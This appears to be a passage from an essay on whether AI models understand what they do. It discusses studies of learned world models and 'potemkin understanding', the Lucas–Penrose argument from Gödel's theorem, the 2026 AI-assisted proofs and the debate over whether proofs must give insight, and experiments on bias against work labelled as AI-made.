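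Beckmann and Queloz also stress that sophisticated methods exist alongside crude ones in the same network. A language model may answer one question by applying a principle and the next by repeating a memorised phrase, so the question of whether it understands may have no single answer, even for one model and one subject.

### Orbits without gravity

A model can make good predictions without learning the principle behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They simulated the orbits in 10 million solar systems and trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

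Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, from the rule that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton explained them by a force of gravity proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. If the network had found Newton's law, it should have learnt to predict the force on a planet from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1 per cent of the forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

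Vafa and colleagues then trained the model on the forces in thousands of other systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and all five were wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time, so the search did not cause the errors.

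Their results for Othello complicate the idea of an internal board. The move their Transformer ranked highest was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. They then retrained it on small sets of made-up labels that depended only on the board. It should have given the same label to different lists of moves that led to the same board, but it did this no more reliably than a network that had never been trained on Othello (0.703 against 0.708, where 1 is perfect). Its Othello training did help with other tasks, such as learning to identify which colour had more discs, which it did with 95.6 per cent accuracy, against 75.4 per cent for the network without that training. Apparently a network can hold a good deal of information about the board without relying on it when it learns something new.

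In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits largely to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own unrelated code. The network therefore had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and it learnt this too roughly to work out the distances it needed to work out gravity.

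Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the network learnt to tolerate its own small errors. With up to 100 past positions as input, the network's internal activity matched Kepler's model, encoding the measurements of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998). With only the last two positions, it encoded the force instead (R² about 0.999, compared with 0.9 for the longer input).

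An ordinary Transformer can therefore learn something like Newton's model, but this one had help from its designers. Liu and colleagues limited it to two positions because they knew Newton's law needs no more, and they found the force because they knew to look for it. They also relied on probes rather than Vafa's test of learning a new task. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, so a designer who cared only about predictions would have kept it.

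People also make good predictions without knowing why they work. Kepler published his ellipses in 1609, and Newton didn't publish the law of gravity that explains them until 1687. Nearly everyone who knows the law today learnt it from a teacher or a book. The first network's failure shows that it lacked Newton's model, but not that a person given the same columns of numbers would have done better.

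Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general models that had surely been trained on text about Newton: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments, along with the force at ten of them, and had to give the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the instructions called the forces only "outcomes", so the models first had to guess what the numbers represented, and no physics students did the same task for comparison.

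### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that an examiner can test a student's understanding of haiku with only a few questions because people misunderstand haiku in a limited number of ways. Anyone who can define a haiku properly can normally recognise one too. If language models misunderstand things in other ways, a good mark in a human examination is much weaker evidence that they understand the subject. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great, for cases where a model answers such questions correctly without understanding the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't rhyme.

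Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. But they made mistakes in applying the concepts they had defined correctly, with error rates of about 27 per cent when recognising examples and 40 per cent when writing or editing them. The researchers report these results as "potemkin rates" of 0.55 for recognition and 0.40 for both writing and editing. They doubled the error rate for recognition so that guessing would score 1.

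In another test, each model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later judged whether what it had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. Not all language models, therefore, are this inconsistent.

The study had no human control group. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes cited as examples. That is plausible for a simple rhyme, but other tasks were harder. One asked for a game in which a player's best strategy is to choose the first action with an exact given probability. Another asked whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as the right answer. Plenty of students can define a concept in game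 theory but then get the example wrong. Assuming without checking that people always apply what they can define would be anthropofabulation.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of problems meant to be easy for people, does give human figures. Four people each tried 315 candidate problems without tools, and 80.3 per cent of their answers were right. The designers then dropped every problem that more than one of the four had missed. Even on the 136 problems they kept, people were wrong 9.2 per cent of the time, and the designers attributed every one of those mistakes to the person, not the question. The results show that people regularly make mistakes about things they presumably understand, although these problems did not test definitions.

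A comparison closer to the potemkin study uses ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about simple ideas such as "above and below". The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports the rules that people and models gave. About 5 per cent of the human rules were wrong, and another 5 per cent fitted the examples but missed the intended idea. For the models, the figures were about 8 and 17 per cent, so models were over three times as likely as people to give an unintended rule that fitted the examples. One could object that such a rule isn't necessarily worse, and that only further puzzles could show whether it fails.

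The seven models in the potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025, and apparently nobody has published a repeat with 2026 models. Newer models have improved greatly on the grid puzzles. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, averaged 12.8 per cent on one large group of concepts, while its slightly smaller successor, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 66.0 per cent. The successor's scores still varied by concept, from 83.3 per cent on puzzles about centres to 71.1 per cent on the difference between filled and unfilled shapes. Because scores rose so much in one generation, the potemkin rates of 2025 are weak evidence about current models.

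## Mathematical insight: from Gödel-based arguments to the AI proofs of 2026

Most claims that machines lack an ability rest on what machines could do at the time. The philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued instead from a result in logic, Gödel's incompleteness theorem. They held that human mathematicians can see truths that no computer could prove. If they are right, solving famous problems, however many, would not show that a computer has this ability.

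### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a list of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check every step. About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a proof in such a system as a sequence of statements in which each statement B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A then B" (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*).

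In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to take any formal system F that includes ordinary arithmetic and construct a statement G(F) about whole numbers that amounts to "F does not prove G(F)". If F proved G(F), F could also prove that this proof exists, and would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G(F), which means G(F) is true.

Lucas built his argument on this in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961):

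1. A machine that produces theorems by following a program corresponds to a formal system F, whose theorems are the statements the machine can produce.
2. If F is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G(F).
3. A human mathematician who examines F can construct G(F) and see that it is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that this machine cannot.
5. The same goes for every other machine, so no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

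Lucas wrote, "Gödel's theorem seems to me to prove that Mechanism is false." Mechanism is the view that minds can be explained as machines. His claim covers all machines, present and future, and unlike most people who make claims about what machines can never do, he offered a proof.

Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and refined it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), where he concluded that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm in order to ascertain mathematical truth". A sound algorithm yields only truths. He argued separately that we are unlikely to be using an unsound algorithm, or a sound one we could never recognise as sound. He inferred that the brain uses a physical process that no computer can simulate, which he hoped a future theory of quantum gravity would describe. In his view, a device that used the same physics might understand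 mathematics, but no computer would, however it was programmed.

### Turing's reply and the problem of consistency

Turing had answered an earlier form of the argument in 1950. He granted that every particular machine has limits, but said that people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has none. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that outwitting one machine doesn't mean outwitting them all, since another may be cleverer. In a 1947 lecture he had said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem limits machines that never contradict themselves, but a machine that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects them would be more like a mathematician.

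Lucas answered the point about cleverer machines by saying that he didn't need to beat them all at once, because he could find the Gödel statement of whichever machine his opponent proposed as a model of his mind. But this works only if he can tell that the machine is consistent, which his third premise takes for granted.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already identified this gap in 1960. A mathematician can prove that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, but F can prove that too. To assert G(F) itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem doesn't give people a better way to find out whether a system is consistent, especially not one as complicated as a human mind. The logician Gottlob Frege thought his axioms were sound until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction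 from them.

Lucas replied that our inconsistencies are slips, which we correct when we notice them, and that an inconsistent machine would prove any statement. But programmers can build a machine that withdraws a statement when it finds a contradiction. And even if we count only the statements that people would still accept after every correction, nobody can say whether they are consistent, because nobody has a list of them.

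In 1962 another philosopher, C. H. Whiteley, offered a parallel to Lucas's argument, a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence. Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, while the rest of us can see that it is true. Nobody would conclude from this that we have a faculty of insight that Lucas lacks.

Penrose tried to close the gap in 1994. Suppose a mathematician assumes that F captures all her reasoning. She believes that her reasoning is sound, so she also believes that the larger system formed by adding this assumption to F is sound. She then concludes that the larger system's Gödel statement is true. That system cannot prove the statement, so F did not capture all her reasoning. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from her certainty that she is sound. Any reasoner with that certainty runs into a contradiction,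 whether or not it is a machine.

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in 1951, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. He believed the first, but he didn't think his theorem proved it, and he seems to have been right about that. Lucas and Penrose gave a real argument, so it would be unfair to accuse them of mere prejudice, but their argument needs a premise about human reliability that they could not establish.

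### The results of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. According to Pearls and Irritations' *Is AI really as a good as a pure mathematician?*, which relies on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, the prompt only stated the problem. People supplied the question and the mathematics the model learnt from, but apparently no hints.

In August Anthropic asked a research version of its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some that are easy to describe, all have a real part of exactly ½. If true, this would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Howlett reports in *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* that Claude soon gave up on the hypothesis and turned to the related question of how many of the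 zeros can be proved to have this real part. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent do, and Claude raised the proven minimum to 67.2 per cent. It tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate copies of itself check its approaches, while the humans mostly told it to keep going. James Maynard of Oxford said that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which Claude's result seemed to provide.

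OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling it. De Toffoli and Duede recall in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the announcement started a heated dispute over how much of the work was human. In October OpenAI released 377 more results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta* article summarised in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

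Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November after months of repeated work with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of his account. Alpöge was combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work towards the right full-scale counterpart, but he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

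He gives one example of Claude's contribution. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove a version of the hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. His method bounds the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repetitions, so if each solution counts *m* times, there are at most *d*/*m* solutions. The method detects repeated zeros by differentiating, which is impossible with whole numbers, so the new proof imitates the repetition with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a weighted count of primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

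Alpöge's employer sells Claude, so he has some interest in praising it. But he also describes his own substantial part in the proof, which an employee who wanted only to advertise could have left out. The proof also draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, as Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta*, and people produced nearly all of that work.

Alpöge published no readable paper, only 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after establishing four things:

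- Lean's standard library states the Riemann hypothesis correctly.
- The 17 million lines compile without errors.
- What they prove is exactly that statement.
- Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks and found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator on a finite-dimensional complex space always maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude's paper constructs an operator that has no such subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence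 solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a 2026 post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

Some results owed more to a human method. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how many independent solutions in fractions its equation has. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. *Quanta Magazine* (2026) covered the searches in an article titled *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. They didn't settle whether ranks can grow without limit.

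### What the proofs refute

These results overtook a series of sceptical judgments, most of which were about what AI could not yet do. After AI models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a mathematics professor asked in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* whether AI would replace professionals, and answered, "I'm still waiting for the proof." In December 2025 the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). Nine months later he signed a declaration that AI can solve major problems in many fields, though his earlier assessment may have been accurate when he made it.

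The First Proof project gave AI systems research problems whose solutions nobody had posted online. After the first ten problems, Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". In June, the best system produced passing solutions to six of the next ten. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that this result fell short of top mathematicians. That assessment was fair given the score, but it poorly predicted how AI would perform over the next six months.

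Forecasts with dates were easier to refute. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as late as July, and 2035 a week before the announcement. Claude did no better, putting the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent in a forecast that Mowshowitz reproduces. So wounded human pride can't be the whole explanation for these underestimates.

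Maynard's best-known remark, made about Claude's August result, was that "there is no pathway for any of these approaches" to the Riemann hypothesis itself. The November proof does not contradict him, because he ruled out only those approaches and the proof used a different method, descended from Stepanov's.

None of this affects the logic of Lucas's argument. A proof in Lean is a derivation in a fixed formal system, and Lucas accepted that machines could produce those. He denied only that a machine could prove its own Gödel statement. The Riemann hypothesis is not Lean's Gödel statement, because it has a proof in Lean.

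The proofs do weaken one reason the argument is attractive. Penrose wanted to explain how mathematicians see deep truths, and proposed that they need a power no computer has. A computer has now found much of a proof that eluded generations of mathematicians. If people do have such a power, the theorem they most wanted didn't require it. A defender of the argument could say that Claude relied on this power indirectly, by learning from human mathematics. That is possible, but it would mean that a computer can learn from the products of human insight and then go further than people did.

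The checks on the proof also bear on Lucas's third premise. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false proof, but this guarantee holds only "relative to set theory". Gödel's result about consistency makes some such assumption unavoidable. Mathematicians accept it because, as Terence Tao writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the present foundations "have survived a century of strenuous testing". This is good evidence, but it comes from experience, and a machine could have it too.

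### Whether a proof has to give insight

After computers had verified the proof, the debate turned to whether it should count as one. De Toffoli and Duede, who put the word "proof" in quotation marks, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable because it gives each mathematician a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word. In principle, "one can go back and check a proof all by oneself". The magazine that published their article called this a "radical new definition", but De Toffoli and Duede present it as the way proofs have worked for most of history.

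The dispute over the four-colour theorem shows that they have the stronger argument. The theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by supposing that there was a smallest map that needed five colours and showing that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then ran for more than a thousand hours, doing more work than anyone could check by hand, to show that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map, because one could always colour a smaller map with four colours and extend the colouring.

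The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to Appel and Haken's proof in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He held that a proof should convince mathematicians, that it should be formalisable, and that a person should be able to survey it from beginning to end. Appel and Haken's proof failed the last requirement, so accepting it meant changing what "proof" meant. De Toffoli and Duede's standard is very close to Tymoczko's. Nobody invented that standard to exclude Claude, since Tymoczko applied it in 1979 to two human mathematicians using a computer.

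This standard is old, but it may still be a bad one. It combines two demands, one of which is that we shouldn't have to take a theorem on trust. Alpöge's proof meets that demand fairly well, since Rubinstein published his scripts and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks. They still have to trust the checking programs and the hardware, but several people wrote the checkers independently. By comparison, the classification of finite simple groups, a human result, is spread over thousands of pages, and most mathematicians who use it rely on the word of specialists. A commenter on *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) made the same comparison in reply to the number theorist Brian Conrad, who had called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

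The other demand is that the proof should explain the theorem, and Alpöge's proof did this badly, at least on the day he released it. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in the Lean community, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Persiflage, who writes about number theory, accepts this but disagrees with Conrad. He argues that in the past a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that this is no longer true. He compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in an infinite library and takes it off the shelf, though he later agreed with a reader that this makes Alpöge sound too passive.

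A rival manuscript shows the reverse, an argument that mathematicians can read and discuss but that does not prove its conclusion. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a human proof appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people, with AI coding agents, then translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Masullo had said that the draft was far from ready, but it has a weaker claim to be called a proof than the one Alpöge announced.

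It would be clearer to say that Alpöge's proof establishes the theorem but doesn't yet explain it. Hilbert's definition, which doesn't mention insight, covers the first claim. This wording keeps what is right in De Toffoli and Duede's complaint without implying that the hypothesis is still in doubt.

### What solving problems was for

The best-known response to the AI proofs of 2026 is *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao posted on 11 September. In it, he and 24 other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can solve major problems. They object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because they regard a solution as "only a tool and proxy" for what mathematicians want, an understanding of the ideas behind it. In the past, they write, a solution to a famous problem was "a certain sign of new insights", and mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the solution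 until students could learn it from a textbook.

For generations, mathematicians gave their highest honours to people who solved hard problems. Just as machines began to solve such problems, the winners of those honours said that solving them had never been the point of mathematics. Sceptics could easily suspect that this was an evasion.

Critics who expect mathematical intuition from machines, and not only proofs, are mostly applying an older standard. In 1929 the number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote that mathematicians can "do nothing but point", as a guide points out a distant peak, and that proofs are largely rhetoric to help the pupil see it. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) cites Hardy in support of the view that mathematicians prized proof because it was the only practical way to check intuitions on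 a large scale.

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, wrote in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that the measure of mathematicians' success is whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof".

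Thurston also applied this standard to himself. As a young man he proved one theorem after another about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a style that few people could follow. Other mathematicians left the subject because they concluded that he was finishing it off. He came to regret this, and when he moved to a different field he put more effort into helping others understand it. The medallists fear that AI will do to all of mathematics roughly what Thurston thought he had done to foliations.

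Still, few mathematicians had lived by the standard. In one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal, but points out that universities and journals have always rewarded output. He finds it strange to build such institutions and then blame machines for being efficient. In the other response, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and that what counts as understanding has changed before. Both points are fair. Understanding is an old ideal, but the proposal to take credit away from people or machines that only produce output, the measure everyone used in practice, is new.

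Tao's essay, based on a lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, is more candid about this than the declaration. He divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to accept and use it, and bringing the result into the standard theory, "given its right proof rather than its first proof". He admits that only the first stage was ever an explicit goal. The others could stay implicit because a person who found a proof usually understood it and could help with the rest. AI breaks that connection and can produce proofs faster than people can absorb them. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for the later stages, which he calls digestion.

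Tao can't have made up the objection to deal with Alpöge's announcement, because his essay is dated 18 August, three months earlier. It warns that a computer might soon verify the proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. The Clay Institute had an even older rule that a prize-winning solution must be published and win general acceptance over two years. It still hasn't decided whether to pay for the Riemann hypothesis, because the rules date from "a pre-AI era", as its president says in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026).

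The declaration makes one doubtful prediction, that without willing mathematicians to develop them, "AI-conceived ideas would never become fully alive". This is true by definition if an idea is alive only when people understand it, but if it means that machines can't digest ideas, it is a "never" claim with little evidence. Within days of the November announcement, a team at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to less than a fiftieth of its length. Rubinstein directed Claude and two other models as they wrote a 265-page explanation. Both are early steps, and the explanation relies on thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove. Tao thinks AI's record at exposition is mixed, because it dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the new ideas, but he expects it to improve.

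People still learn by working through a proof themselves. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine re-derived Claude's August result more intuitively and then went beyond it. Speaking to Live Science (*'This is what happened with Claude and me'*), he compared Claude to big machines that pull a treasure out of an archaeological site, whereas people dig carefully to learn how it got there. Even a failed attempt can teach something. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who declined to sign the declaration, recalls in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) how much he learnt at about eleven from trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

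### Five pages instead of 17 million lines

The complaint that AI proofs are unreadable was partly about Alpöge's choices. He first said he had withheld a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted the figure was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Alpöge also guessed that most of it was unnecessary, and the shortened version supports that guess.

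Some of the difficulty may remain even in short proofs, because AI systems seem to build them differently from humans. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results each proof used. Different AI runs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human proofs, and the gap was more likely to appear where the proofs were complex. This doesn't show that the AI proofs are harder to learn from. Rejecting a proof only because a human would have arranged it differently would be mechanistic chauvinism.

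The invariant subspace paper is five pages long. A specialist can read it, check it without a computer and explain it to a seminar, so it can meet Tymoczko's demand for a proof that a person can survey, and De Toffoli and Duede's demand that mathematicians be able to share it. Critics who objected only to length should accept it, but those who wanted insight can still ask whether the construction shows *why* such an operator exists. It is too early to say what specialists will learn from it.

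Short answers can fail that test. After AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a system of polynomials can be reversed, Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University told reporters that the result mostly showed there are "a lot of polynomials". In Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he compares such results to a tablet from Moses that reads "Cancer can be cured", which would be welcome news but wouldn't help anyone find the cure.

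Human counterexamples are open to the same complaint. Per Enflo answered the invariant subspace question for a wider class of spaces, Banach spaces, with a construction so intricate that his roughly hundred-page paper, submitted in 1981, did not appear until 1987. Mathematicians found the paper very hard to read, but they accepted it as a proof and gave Enflo the credit.

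## Why the claims are revised: threatened identity, lost mystery and poor tests

In September 2026, when machines had just begun to solve famous mathematical problems, 25 Fields medallists said that solving such problems was only a proxy for what mathematicians want. People had reacted similarly to machines' success at chess and Go. This pattern, in which a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it, is usually called the AI effect.

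Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her history of early AI research, that every time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, there was "a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking" (quoted in Krašovec, *The AI effect today*, 2025). The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that each time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, "it stops being magical" (quoted in The Daily Omnivore, *AI Effect*, 2013).

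The computer scientist Larry Tesler stated this idea as a theorem in about 1970. People usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but Tesler writes in *CV*, a page about his own sayings, that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

The misquotation of Tesler is about which problems belong to a research field. Machines have read printed addresses for decades, and few people still call this AI, but people can stop using that label without changing their minds about what reading requires. Tesler's own version is about intelligence itself. If people used the word "intelligence" as he described, no machine could ever count as intelligent, whatever it did.

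Critics have sometimes said that a task doesn't need intelligence before any machine has done it. Turing's critics dismissed chess in the 1940s, when no machine could play a decent game, and Dreyfus had separated "counting out" from "zeroing in" 32 years before Deep Blue won. Krašovec's claim that critics only deny the intelligence afterwards is therefore too strong. But many revisions did come afterwards, and there are at least three explanations for them, which predict different things.

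Suppose a computer beats everyone at a card game, and people then say the game never needed much intelligence. One explanation is that the win threatens their sense of being special. If so, those who care most about human uniqueness should downgrade the game most, even if they don't know how the computer plays. Another is that the game has lost its mystery. If so, people should change their minds when somebody explains the program rather than when it wins. A third is that the game was a poor test. If so, people should lose interest in it if they find that the computer can't do the other things good card players can do, and stay interested if it can.

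### Threatened identity

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in the threat explanation when they saw how people reacted to AlphaGo's wins. Santoro recalled that people often seemed defensive and that the conversation would drift to what AI "couldn't yet do" (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*). Social identity theory holds that people define their own group by contrast with other groups. If machines have become a rival group, people should start to emphasise the traits machines lack and play down those they share with machines.

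Santoro and Monin listed twenty human traits. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI (such as using logic, using language and remembering) and ten as distinctively human (such as having a personality, being moral and feeling love). A survey of 200 people confirmed this split. About 800 others then read an article, either on the AI revolution or on the remarkable abilities of trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential. Across five studies with 5,111 participants, Santoro and Monin kept finding this difference, even when they merely told people that AI was improving. They call this the AI effect too, although it is a shift in what people consider essential to being human, not in what they count as intelligence.

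Santoro and Monin had also predicted that readers would downgrade the traits humans share with machines. But readers who had just learnt how good machines were at logic and language still rated those traits as essential to being human as other readers did. This counts against the idea that people stop seeing an ability as essentially human as soon as a machine has it. It also doesn't fit a comparison in Santoro and Monin's own summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. They liken the effect to the way pocket calculators made mental algebra irrelevant to showing true intelligence, which would be a downgrade.

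A defender of the simple story could fairly reply that the study's question doesn't test that story, because someone can consistently hold that language is essential to being human and that a chatbot's language shows no intelligence. But then the study doesn't support it either.

The rise in the distinctive traits may not come from a feeling of threat. People who have just read about machines and are then asked what is essential to being human might think they are being asked how humans differ from machines. Personality and love are sensible answers to that question. Santoro and Monin ran a study to check whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but participants could interpret the question this way without trying to please anyone.

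The participants also read their articles in the months before ChatGPT appeared, when a sense of humour could be listed as distinctively human without much argument. Researchers could repeat the study to see whether people still consider humour essential now that chatbots make jokes. This would better test whether people drop traits that machines acquire.

Krašovec suggests a different motive. We experience our own intelligence as self-awareness, so we find it hard to imagine one without the other. If we admitted that a machine was intelligent, we would feel pushed to admit that it was aware, which most of us are sure is false, so we deny that it is intelligent. This fits critics like Jefferson, who demanded that a machine feel the emotions in the sonnet it writes. It would also explain why people treated the feeble ELIZA as a person, since nobody seriously thought it might be one.

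Krašovec thinks the AI effect was rare when programs were weak, but McCorduck's chorus of critics complained even about programs that played checkers. He also calls the early programs unintelligent because they only applied preset rules. If he is right about that, some of those critics were right too, and could have objected simply because they had noticed it.

### What an "AI" label does

Experiments with labels come closer to isolating prejudice, because everyone judges the same work and only the stated author differs. *Defending Humankind* (Millet and colleagues, 2023) reported four such experiments with 1,708 participants, using music in the Netherlands and paintings and art posters in Britain. According to the review in *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026), people felt less awe at work labelled as AI-made, and judged it less creative in the experiments that asked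 about creativity. The bias was stronger in people who believed that only humans can be creative.

The threat explanation predicts that last result, but we would also expect it if people were applying a belief they already held. Someone who thinks machines can't be creative will infer from the label that the painting isn't creative, just as someone who thinks a factory makes bad shoes will expect little of a pair made there. A person can hold this belief about machines, and be wrong, without feeling threatened.

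The label penalty is persistent. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 preregistered experiments in which 27,491 participants read samples of creative writing. People rated a sample lower if they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it, apparently because it then seemed less authentic. Making the AI seem more human or describing the work as a collaboration did not reliably reduce the penalty. The average penalty was only 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, and it may have changed since the experiments, which ran from March 2023 to June 2024.

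Nikolova and colleagues found the same in nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people in early 2025. Participants rated three slogans that encouraged people to drink enough water. Half read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half read that AI-powered marketing software had. The second group rated the slogans lower and found the task very slightly less meaningful (by 0.07 standard deviations).

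At the end of their experiment, Nikolova and colleagues invited everyone to suggest a slogan of their own. About a quarter did, and the AI label cut the share by 3.4 percentage points, mostly because of the Dutch participants. A threat to people's creative identity could have led to either a fall or a rise, because people might give up or might try harder to show what humans can do, so neither result would support that explanation much. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), which measured effort differently, people who thought they had read an AI story then typed 19 per cent more words in a one-minute copying task.

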